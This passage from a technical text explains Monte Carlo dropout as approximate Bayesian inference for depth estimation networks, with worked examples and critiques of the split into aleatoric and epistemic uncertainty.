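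The choice of family for q limits what the approximation can express. If q puts all its probability on one setting of the weights, the method reduces to ordinary training with a penalty from the prior and gives no spread from which to estimate uncertainty. The mean-field family gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that this family tends to understate the uncertainty because it ignores correlations between weights. A Gaussian that included all the correlations would need about 300 trillion numbers for the small depth model.

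### From dropout training to an approximate posterior

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so no unit can rely too heavily on others. Most implementations divide the surviving outputs by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, to keep the average signal unchanged. After training, practitioners normally switch dropout off. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) argued that this discards information, because a network trained with dropout contains an approximate posterior.

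Their argument begins with the family of distributions. Let M be the matrix of learned weights in one layer and z a random mask with one entry per input unit, each equal to 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The random weight matrix is

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z).$$

Dropping unit j is equivalent to setting column j of W to zero. Each mask therefore gives a different network, and the masks together define the distribution q(W). If the dropout rate is fixed, the learned matrices M are the only adjustable parameters of q(W).

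The data term, −𝔼_q[log p(𝒟 | W)], is a sum over training examples. Each example's contribution is an average over all dropout masks, but a single random mask gives an unbiased estimate of it. With a Gaussian likelihood of constant variance, that estimate is the squared error of the masked network, up to scale and a constant. A dropout training step computes this same squared error.

The remaining term is the divergence from the prior. For a broad Gaussian prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. The two terms together give

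$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f^{\widehat{W}_i}(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\|M_\ell\|^2,$$

where N is the number of training examples, $\widehat{W}_i$ is the masked set of weights drawn for example i, and ℓ runs over the layers. (The full version also penalizes the biases.) People were already minimizing this loss for other reasons. On Gal and Ghahramani's reading, they had been doing variational inference without intending to.

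The derivation treats dropout as an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built up in layers, and assumes dropout before every weight layer. Dropout masks put all the probability on finitely many points in weight space, so the KL divergence from a smooth prior is infinite. The derivation avoids this by replacing the points with very narrow Gaussians. Foong and colleagues therefore remark that the dropout objective is not strictly a variational bound.

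A practical condition is easier to overlook. The match between the two losses fixes the noise variance that goes with a given weight decay:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2N\lambda}{(1-p)\,l^2},$$

where l is a length-scale that sets the width of the prior. If someone doubles the training set and leaves λ alone, the implied noise variance doubles as well, although the sensor has not changed. To keep the Bayesian reading consistent, λ has to fall in proportion to 1/N.

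### The algorithm for a dense network

The procedure itself is short:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. For a new image, keep dropout on and run the network T times with fresh masks, which gives T depth maps.
3. At each pixel, take the mean of the T depths as the prediction and their variance as the model uncertainty.

If $\hat{y}_t$ is the depth that pass t gives for a pixel, the two results are

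$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat{y}_t-\bar{y}\big)^2.$$

Some implementations divide by T instead of T − 1, which makes little difference beyond a few passes. In many software libraries, the switch that turns on dropout also puts other layers, such as batch normalization, into training mode. Those layers should stay in test mode, or the spread will include their fluctuations too.

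Suppose five passes give depths of 2.98, 3.01, 3.00, 3.02 and 2.99 m for a pixel on a floorboard, and 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 and 4.0 m for a pixel on the harp. Both means are 3.00 m. The standard deviation is under 2 cm on the floorboard and 72 cm on the harp, so the uncertainty map distinguishes two pixels that have the same value in the depth map.

Gal and Ghahramani first demonstrated the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and tested them far beyond it. With dropout switched off, the network predicted a senseless value with no sign that it was unreliable. With MC dropout, the prediction was still senseless, but the spread around it was wide. The spread also depended on the type of unit. Their figure shows two standard deviations for a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which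 output zero for negative inputs, but they had to draw eight for a network of smooth tanh units to make the uncertainty visible.

### Choices that change the uncertainty

The **dropout rate** has the most direct effect on the model variance. At a rate of p, a unit that would output a instead outputs 0 with probability p and a/(1 − p) otherwise, so its variance is a²p/(1 − p). The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a rate of 10%, 0.25 at 20% and 1 at 50%, so going from 10% to 50% multiplies the variance by nine unless the weights adapt. Kendall and Gal used 20% for their depth networks, and Landgraf and colleagues used 10%. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) reports that most vision models kept 50% because trying alternatives took too much computation. Model variances from networks with different dropout rates are therefore hard to compare, even if both are in square metres.

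People usually choose the dropout rate by trying several values. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a search over dropout rates and weight decays in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the final model used 12.5%. Such a search finds the most accurate classifier, which may not give the best uncertainty estimates. Gal and Ghahramani chose the rate by the likelihood of held-out data. This criterion is better for estimating uncertainty because it also depends on the predicted spread.

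Which layers have dropout also matters. The derivation assumes dropout in every layer, and Kendall and Gal came close by placing it after each convolution. Bayesian SegNet, an earlier network for labelling street scenes, worked best with dropout only in the middle layers of the encoder and decoder. The method treats the weights of a layer without dropout as known exactly. If only the decoder has dropout, and the encoder turns the harp into nearly the same features as a chair, the sampled depth maps will differ no more for the harp than for chairs.

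Dropout in a convolutional network can remove either single values or whole channels, and removing whole channels is called **spatial dropout**. A channel is one grid of features covering the image, and neighbouring values in it tend to be similar. Suppose a 3 × 3 convolution sums nine equal values with equal weights, at a dropout rate of 20%. If each value has its own mask, the standard deviation of the sum is about 17% of its mean, because the nine random effects partly cancel. If the whole channel shares one mask, the standard deviation is 50% of the mean.

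Whole-channel dropout also fits the Bayesian argument better. It removes the same convolution weights at every position, so each pass applies a single network to the entire image, whereas using a separate mask at each position in effect changes the weights across the image. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (2023) uses spatial dropout to build a Bayesian neural network for spintronic hardware.

The **number of passes** T controls the sampling noise in the uncertainty map. For roughly Gaussian predictions, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(T − 1)), which is 47% for ten passes and 20% for fifty. With ten passes, the estimates for two independent pixels with the same underlying variance would differ by a factor of two or more about a third of the time. Landgraf and colleagues used ten passes, Kendall and Gal used 50, and Gal and colleagues used 10,000 for small networks on tabular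 data. More passes give a more precise estimate of the spread under dropout, but they do not bring the dropout distribution closer to the true posterior.

### What the passes cost

Gal and Ghahramani suggested that the passes could run in parallel, so that MC dropout would take no longer than a single prediction. This holds only while the hardware can run all the passes at once. In *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation using Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2019), the running time barely changed up to five passes, the most the graphics processor could handle in parallel, and then rose sharply. The extra passes had little effect on that study's measure of uncertainty quality. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same point about parallel passes on devices with limited resources.

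Dense networks fill a processor quickly, because they keep large grids of features in memory. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 ms for a 640 × 480 image, and they report that 50 samples often made such a network 50 times slower, which would mean 7.5 seconds per image. Landgraf and colleagues timed ten passes on Depth Anything V2 and found a nearly exact tenfold slowdown at every size:

| Depth Anything V2 encoder | Weights | One pass | Ten passes | Images per second with ten passes |
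|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.8 million | 12.9 ms | 128.4 ms | 7.8 |
| Base | 97.5 million | 24.9 ms | 248.4 ms | 4.0 |
| Large | 335.3 million | 57.1 ms | 569.8 ms | 1.8 |

Adding a variance output to the small model left the time unchanged at 12.9 ms. Training with dropout was only slightly slower, at 30 seconds per pass through the training set instead of 27, but it made depth estimates somewhat less accurate.

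Restricting dropout to the last layers saves most of this time, because the system can run the earlier layers once and reuse their features. If the earlier layers account for 80% of the computation, ten passes through the rest bring the total to 2.8 times that of a single prediction. As already described, however, the spread then does not reflect uncertainty in the encoder.

### A variance that need not shrink with more data

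Ian Osband raised the best-known objection in a 2016 workshop paper. Model uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but the randomness in MC dropout comes from a rate that the designer sets. A model with one weight makes the problem plain. Let the weight be w = 2, the input x = 1 and the dropout rate 0.2. The output is 2/0.8 = 2.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its mean is 2 and its variance is

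$$0.8 \times 2.5^2 - 2^2 = 1.$$

This calculation does not use the number of training examples, N. If the labels have a noise variance of 1 and the prior is broad, the true posterior variance of w is about 1/N, which is 0.01 after 100 examples and 0.0001 after 10,000, while the dropout variance is 1 in both cases.

It might seem that training would correct this by changing w. Averaged over masks, the squared error for an average label $\bar{y}$ is

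$$(\bar{y} - w)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,w^2$$

plus a constant. More examples do not alter the balance between these two terms, because the loss averages both over the data. With $\bar{y}$ = 2.5 and p = 0.2, the minimum is at w = 2 for any N, so the weight in the example is the one that dropout training would actually reach (leaving weight decay aside). The mean prediction of 2 is then also too low.

A large network can divide the work of one unit among K units with separate masks, which reduces the variance to 1/K of its former value. The variance therefore depends on how training arranges the weights, and the data influence that arrangement. Kendall and Gal trained depth networks on a quarter, half and all of the Make3D training images, always with a dropout rate of 20%. The average dropout variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78. The strict version of Osband's claim, that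 the variance does not depend on the amount of data, is therefore false for real depth networks. However, nothing in the method makes the variance shrink at the right rate. The squared error also fell by more than half in this experiment, so the variance may have fallen mainly because the networks had improved, regardless of the posterior.

The problem is most serious for systems that gather their own data. An agent that explores wherever its uncertainty is high would keep returning to familiar places if its uncertainty about them never fell. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later argued that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to such sequential decisions. A depth system with the same problem would keep flagging harps after training on several hundred of them.

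### Learning the dropout rate

Gal and colleagues accept the premise of the objection. With a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but those weights are needed to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy and reply that the rate should be a parameter of the variational distribution q, so that it adapts to the data and approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit. A manual search could find a suitable rate for a small model, but in a deep network with a separate rate for each layer, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with depth.

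Concrete Dropout learns the rates by gradient descent along with the weights. For this it needs a part of the KL divergence that ordinary dropout can leave out. For a layer with K input units, the divergence from the prior is approximately

$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pushes the dropout rate toward 50%. Because the loss divides the term by N, its influence shrinks as the dataset grows, and the squared error, which dropout increases, pushes the rate toward zero. The term is also multiplied by K, so large layers need more data before their rates fall.

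A mask that is either 0 or 1 gives no gradient with respect to p. The method therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation. For each unit it draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$d = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

then multiplies the unit's output by 1 − d. With t = 0.1, the value in the published code, d is almost always close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.2, for example, u = 0.5 gives d ≈ 0.000001 and keeps the unit, while u = 0.9 gives d ≈ 0.9997 and drops it. Small changes in p now change d smoothly.

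Gal and colleagues first tested learned dropout rates on points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the model uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned rates fell, as they should, but only from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The factor p/(1 − p) thus fell from about 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67 while the data increased a thousandfold. In the one-weight model, matching the true posterior at 10,000 examples with w = 2 would require a dropout rate of about 0.0025%, so the model uncertainty in the experiment must have fallen largely through changes in the weights.

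On standard benchmarks, learned dropout rates did about as well as rates chosen by hand. Over nine tabular regression datasets, hand-tuned dropout had an average rank of 2.56 for test likelihood among the four methods compared (lower is better). Concrete Dropout ranked 3.56, or 2.44 after an extra step that refitted the noise level. In a network that labels street scenes, learning the rates raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4% and improved calibration. Starting rates from 5% to 50% led to similar final rates. The learned rates were high in the second and last layers and almost zero in the first and middle layers, unlike the hand-tuned rates in Bayesian SegNet.

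Concrete Dropout is therefore a good way to avoid a computationally demanding search, but it only partly answers Osband. The user still has to set the strength of the two penalties, and Gal and colleagues chose the prior's length-scale for each tabular dataset by validation performance. The method also learns only one rate per layer, which can correct the overall size of the variance but gives no direct control over which inputs receive more of it. The overall size hardly matters for ranking the pixels of one image, and a single constant fitted on held-out data could correct it. Deciding whether a harp should stand out from a chair depends on how the variance differs between inputs.

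### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues showed that the pattern of uncertainty across inputs can also be wrong. If the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, a sensible method should be less certain in the gap than in either cluster. They proved that MC dropout cannot do this in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units if dropout is not applied to the inputs.

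The proof is short. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its hidden units, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b, where aᵢ is a linear function of the input (plus a constant) and ψ replaces negative values with zero. Dropout makes the weights wᵢ random and independent of each other, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2.$$

Each squared term is zero on one side and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so between any two points it never exceeds the higher of its values at those points. If the variance is low in both clusters, it must also be low throughout the gap. With two hidden units, ψ(x) and ψ(−x), and a weight variance of 0.01 for each, the output variance is 0.01 at x = −1 and x = 1 but zero at x = 0, where there are no data.

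A better optimizer, prior or dropout rate cannot remove this limit, because it follows from the independence of the masks. The Bayesian model is not the cause either, since on a two-cluster regression problem Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a markedly larger variance in the gap between the clusters, while MC dropout was as confident there as at the data.

The theorem does not carry over to depth networks, which have many layers. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, dropout can approximate any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely. But training does not necessarily find the right variance, and in their experiments with deeper networks it still produced similar overconfidence between clusters of training data. These experiments used small problems with few input dimensions, where new points often fall between old ones, so they give little indication of how often photographs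 fall in such gaps. They do weaken the common assumption that dropout variance rises whenever an input is far from the training data.

### Whether the approximation is Bayesian

Le Folgoc and colleagues go further and call MC dropout essentially non-Bayesian. They test it on a regression model with ten weights, whose posterior can be computed exactly. Dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of this model, none of which generated the data. It therefore gives the true model zero probability, and the divergence between the exact posterior and the dropout approximation is infinite. The divergence was 3.19 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.84 for a Gaussian with correlations.

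Le Folgoc and colleagues also question the many separate peaks that Gal and Ghahramani had noted in the dropout distribution. The peaks sit at the learned weights and at every version of them with some entries set to zero. Their positions follow from the masks, so they appear even when the true posterior has a single peak, and they cannot move independently to match a posterior that has several. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that MC dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, and then samples the masks from that prior without updating it on the data.

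The infinite divergence is less serious than it sounds for a warning system. Any finite collection of networks gives zero probability to the exact true weights, but its predictions may still spread out where its outputs are unreliable. The point about the masks is more serious because it leads back to Osband's complaint. With a fixed dropout rate, the data determine the weights that the masks act on but do not affect how likely each mask is.

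*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) defends dropout without relying on a posterior. It treats dropout as an implicit bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to resampled versions of the data. On this view, each mask removes some of what the network learned, roughly as if part of the training set had been missing. The paper acknowledges that applying random masks to a trained network does not reproduce the effect of training on different data, and that dividing by 1 − p is a practical correction with no basis in the bootstrap.

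## Combining data uncertainty and model uncertainty

One network can have both a variance output and dropout. Each of its T passes then gives a mean μ_t and a variance σ_t² for each pixel. Kendall and Gal combined these into a single total variance in 2017, and most work on regression still uses their formula.

### The total variance of one pixel

Imagine picking one pass at random and then drawing a depth y from the distribution which that pass predicts. For pass t, the average of y² is σ_t² + μ_t², because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Averaging over the passes and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives

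$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\sigma_t^2+\mu_t^2\big)-\bar{\mu}^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t-\bar{\mu}\big)^2}_{\text{variance of the predicted means}}.$$

This is the law of total variance. Researchers usually call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with the general version, published in 2018. The derivation does not assume a Gaussian, so it also works for a Laplace output with σ_t² = 2b_t².

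Suppose four passes give these values for one pixel:

| Pass | Mean | Predicted variance | Squared distance from the overall mean of 3.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m | 0.04 m² | 0.01 m² |
| 2 | 3.2 m | 0.05 m² | 0.01 m² |
| 3 | 2.8 m | 0.04 m² | 0.09 m² |
| 4 | 3.4 m | 0.07 m² | 0.09 m² |
| Average | 3.1 m | 0.05 m² | 0.05 m² |

The total variance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 square metres, which is a standard deviation of 0.32 m. Adding the standard deviations of the two parts, about 0.22 m each, would overstate the total at 0.45 m, because only the variances add. The formula divides by T. Dividing by T − 1 would raise the second part to 0.067 square metres, a better estimate of the spread under dropout from so few passes, but the two parts would then no longer add up exactly to the variance of the mixture.

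At the chair's outline, all passes might give a mean near 3.5 m and a variance near 2.25, so nearly all of the total would come from the first term. For the harp, the five means in the earlier example have a variance of 0.41, which is added to the total even if the variance output is far too low.

The formula holds for any distribution over the weights. But *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), which applies it to wind power forecasts, notes that the size of each term depends on the distribution chosen. With MC dropout, for example, the second term depends on the dropout rate.

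*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, under squared-error loss, the total variance is the average loss from predicting the mean, calculated under the model's own predictive distribution. If overestimating a distance is more harmful for a robot than underestimating it, the loss is different and the variance is no longer the right measure of uncertainty.

### Accuracy with one or both uncertainties

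Kendall and Gal tested the combination on a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They used the settings already described (20% dropout, 50 passes and the Laplace loss) and trained the network first on 224 × 224 pixel crops and then on full images. For Make3D, they used 400 training and 134 test images and ignored pixels with depths over 70 m.

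The table compares four versions of the network on Make3D. Relative error is the average error as a fraction of the true depth, and logarithmic error compares the base-10 logarithms of the predicted and true depths. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Relative error | RMSE | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uncertainty | 0.167 | 3.92 | 0.064 |
| Aleatoric only | 0.149 | 3.93 | 0.061 |
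| Epistemic only | 0.162 | 3.87 | 0.064 |
| Both | 0.149 | 4.08 | 0.063 |

The variance output lowered the relative error by 11% but left the RMSE almost unchanged, and the network with both uncertainties had the highest RMSE of the four. Learned loss attenuation may explain part of this. Far pixels tend to have large errors, so the network predicts a large scale for them, which reduces their influence on the mean. Relative error mostly reflects the near pixels, while a few large errors far away can dominate the RMSE. Attenuation doesn't explain why adding dropout sampling to the variance output raised the RMSE from 3.93 to 4.08, when sampling alone lowered it from 3.92 to 3.87. Kendall and Gal give one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

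On NYU Depth V2 the combination did slightly better than either uncertainty alone. Its relative error was 0.110, compared with 0.112 for the variance output and 0.114 for dropout. The share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth was 81.7%, compared with 81.6% and 81.1%. Kendall and Gal write that the combination improves depth accuracy, which is fair for NYU Depth V2 but not for the RMSE on Make3D. The gains are also small compared with the improvement from using DenseNet. On Make3D, the plain DenseNet had an RMSE of 3.92, compared with 4.46 for the best earlier method in their comparison.

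The main reason to compute both variances is that they might respond to different problems, though a slightly more accurate mean is a side benefit.

### Less training data and unfamiliar scenes

Kendall and Gal's experiments with smaller training sets and unfamiliar scenes test this. The table gives the full results, with each variance averaged over all pixels of the test images.

| Training images | Test images | RMSE | Average aleatoric variance | Average epistemic variance |
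|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYU Depth V2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYU Depth V2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Within each network, the epistemic variance looks useful for flagging the indoor scenes. It was 1.75 times as high on those scenes for the network trained on all the data, and 1.94 times as high for the one trained on a quarter of it. The aleatoric variance fell in both cases, so it would not have flagged them.

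The absolute values don't carry over from one network to another, though. For the network trained on all of Make3D, a threshold of 4 lies between the averages for familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The network trained on a quarter of it averaged 7.73 on familiar scenes, more than the full network's 4.87 on unfamiliar ones, so the same threshold would flag its typical output even on familiar scenes. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to set the threshold again. Expressing the threshold as a multiple of the network's average on familiar images would help, but the figures above are averages over whole datasets and don't show how much the values for individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

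Distant pixels also complicate the comparison between datasets. Make3D has no labels beyond 70 m, and Kendall and Gal note that these distances dominate the epistemic uncertainty maps. The average of 2.78 on familiar images therefore includes a lot of uncertainty about sky and distant background, which indoor scenes don't contain. Without those pixels, the rise on NYU Depth V2 might have been larger.

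The two variances also do not account for the size of the errors. If a network's total variance is right on average, its average equals the mean squared error. For the network trained on all of Make3D, the average variances add up to 3.27, while the squared RMSE is about 15. The comparison is rough, because the variances include unlabelled pixels and the RMSE of 3.87 matches the dropout-only network in the accuracy table, so the two columns may come from separate networks. Still, the squared RMSE is more than four times the total variance, which suggests that the total was much too small.

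Kendall and Gal also removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and measured the accuracy of the rest, once for a network with only the variance output and once for a network with only MC dropout. Accuracy rose steadily in both cases, and the two curves were very similar. From this, they conclude that the two uncertainties rank pixels similarly, and that a network that models only one partly compensates for the missing one. The curves don't quite prove this, because they could coincide even if filtering by one network's uncertainty removed more bad pixels at outlines and filtering by the other's removed more on rare objects.

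### Experiments on separating the two parts

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the separation of data and model uncertainty on data whose noise they set themselves. They drew 1,000 training points from the curve x sin x between x = 0 and x = 10, with noise that grew with x, and tested small networks up to x = 15. All the networks output a mean and a variance. To produce model uncertainty, they used MC dropout, DropConnect (which drops individual weights instead of units), an ensemble of five networks trained from different random starts, or Flipout (a way of sampling Gaussian weights).

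The first term of the formula differed between methods, so it did not measure only the noise in the data. Beyond x = 10, the ensemble and Flipout predicted a constant noise variance although the true noise kept growing, while a plain network with no model uncertainty predicted an increase. Dropout and DropConnect overestimated the second term on the training range, and Flipout's estimate of it was close to zero in some settings. In a second experiment, on facial expressions, Flipout gave zero epistemic uncertainty even for faces it classified wrongly. The ensemble separated data and model uncertainty best overall, particularly with the β-NLL loss.

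These are tiny networks on a one-dimensional curve, and Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori call the interaction unexpected. With dropout, however, the loss makes some interaction likely. During training, each mask gives its own mean, and the loss compares the predicted variance with the squared residual from that mean. If the variance output is the same for all masks, the best value is

$$\sigma^2 = \text{noise} + \text{squared error of the average mean} + \text{variance of the means across masks}.$$

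The last term is the epistemic term, so adding it again at test time counts it twice. In the one-weight dropout model described earlier, the noise variance is 1, the average prediction is 2 instead of 2.5, and the dropout variance is 1. The fitted variance is therefore 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, and adding the dropout variance again gives 3.25, whereas the expected squared error of the average prediction is only 1.25. A large network may not behave this way, since its variance output can differ between masks and its dropout variance may be small. But the example shows that a term labelled "data uncertainty" can contain model uncertainty even when the network has trained well.

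There is some evidence of the same mixing in depth estimation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) re-examined an evidential network trained on more than 27,000 image and depth pairs from NYU Depth V2. Under a corrected definition of the two uncertainties, most of the uncertainty previously classed as epistemic became aleatoric, and the remaining epistemic part was less helpful. Based on simpler experiments, the paper speculates that the predicted noise width for the depth data tends to be far too large where model uncertainty is large, so it acts as a proxy for model uncertainty as long as the real noise is small.

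*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the largest test, which compared image classification methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier predicts probabilities instead of a mean and variance, so the test used entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. The average entropy of the sampled predictions is the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction, minus that amount, is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

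For all twelve methods that allow this split, the estimates of data and model uncertainty rank the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images are scarcer in ImageNet and therefore harder to learn, but Mucsányi's group estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also measured the two uncertainties with separate methods, using an ordinary classifier's entropy for ambiguity and the distance of an image's features from those of the training images for unfamiliarity. These two measures had a correlation of only 0.15. The high correlations therefore came mainly from the way the formulas split one set of predictions.

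How far this applies to depth is uncertain. A regression network has a separate output for the variance, which might make the two parts easier to separate than in a classifier, where the class probabilities determine both. Mucsányi's group did not test regression tasks because they needed a reference for each image's true ambiguity, which they took from disagreement among several human annotators. Results for segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel, are not encouraging. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites work by Kahl and colleagues in which separation on simulated data did not consistently carry over to real data.

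Correlation is also an imperfect test because distant pixels in depth images may be both noisier and rarer, so even two perfect measures would rise together. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) instead changes one cause at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and adding label noise should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. In its classification experiments, aleatoric uncertainty followed the label noise almost perfectly, but each measure also responded substantially to the other cause.

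Kendall and Gal report half of this test for depth. When they cut the training set to a quarter of its size, the epistemic variance nearly tripled, while the aleatoric variance rose by only 4%. This is better separation than the classification studies would suggest, but it comes from one dataset, and they did not test the effect of noisier labels.

### Objections to the split itself

Better estimates would not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if the two categories are badly defined. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) gives an example in which all but two explanations of a model's data have been ruled out, and the remaining two make opposite predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but almost zero if it means how many models are still plausible. The variance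 formula uses the first definition, so two equally plausible depths of 2 m and 5 m give an epistemic term of 2.25 m², however many alternatives the data have excluded.

People also disagree about how to classify the error of a network that is too simple for its task. Someone who keeps that type of network would call the error aleatoric, while someone willing to replace it would call it epistemic. The article quotes the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the modeller chooses the label and that it shows others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

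Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise a more serious objection for regression. The epistemic term measures only disagreement, so it misses any error that all the sampled networks share. When such an error occurs in training, the variance output absorbs it, which makes the aleatoric term too high while the epistemic term stays low. They demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, and its aleatoric uncertainty there was high while its epistemic uncertainty stayed low, although the prediction was plainly wrong.

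Suppose the true depth in the four-pass example is 4.1 m. The four predictions differ by a few tenths of a metre, but all are too low, by 1 m on average. Neither the data uncertainty nor the model uncertainty necessarily reflects this error. If no similar errors occurred in training, the total uncertainty may not account for it at all.

Disagreement also leaves out part of the uncertainty it is meant to measure. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish variation due to the training procedure, such as random starting weights, from variation due to the sample of training data. An ensemble whose members all train on the same data captures only the first. To measure both, they drew 20 datasets from their artificial problem and trained ten networks on each. Every method they tested estimated less epistemic uncertainty than this reference. For a real dataset, they could only approximate the reference,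 by splitting the data into separate parts.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. In its example, all training data come from one region, where each label is decided by a separate coin toss. In a second region, a single hidden coin toss determines the label. Someone who knew the hidden result could predict that label exactly, so the standard measure counts all of the uncertainty in the second region as epistemic. But Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data would explain away, and no amount of data from the first region would reveal the hidden result. The harp is a similar but less extreme case, because ten thousand more photographs of rooms without harps might do little to reduce the uncertainty about it. A recommendation to collect more data is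 therefore too vague unless it specifies where the data should come from.

### Uses of an imperfect split

The total is still useful despite these problems. For judging whether a depth is likely to be wrong, it does not matter much which term contains the variance, as long as one of them does. Mislabelling alone does not change the total, although double counting and shared errors that neither term captures do. The labels matter when deciding what to do about the uncertainty. If a network has not yet learned to detect thin chair legs and its variance output accounts for the error, a team that trusts the aleatoric label would stop collecting images of chairs even though more would help.

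In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues argue that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is worthwhile if the two parts support different decisions, such as collecting more data for one and asking a person to review the case for the other. They gave each part its own parameters and training target, so the epistemic part learned from prediction errors and the aleatoric part from persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two parts without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar division, in which epistemic uncertainty followed the model's errors, aleatoric uncertainty followed disagreement between people, and the two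 identified different items for correction.

These results suggest that much of the mixing between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty comes from deriving both from the same predictions, and that training separately for each can reduce it. The method would be harder to apply to depth estimation, because the aleatoric part needs examples of real ambiguity and an ordinary depth dataset has only one measurement per pixel.

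A rough epistemic estimate can also be good enough for choosing what to label next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compared the epistemic part of the entropy formula with the total entropy for selecting training examples. The epistemic part was usually the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but selecting with it produced better models. The suggested reason is that it tracks how much the model will learn from the next few labels, which is what the selection depends on. On this view, the mixing that other researchers call entanglement is largely the inaccuracy of any estimate made from limited data.

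For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for shared errors on held-out data, combining several uncertainty methods, and treating the epistemic estimate as a lower bound. The first two recommendations are sound, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. In the one-weight model, the dropout variance was 100 times the true posterior variance after 100 examples. Ensembles can also overestimate uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that when networks fit their training data exactly, their disagreement can depend on the scale chosen for the random initial weights, and can be far above or below the true uncertainty.

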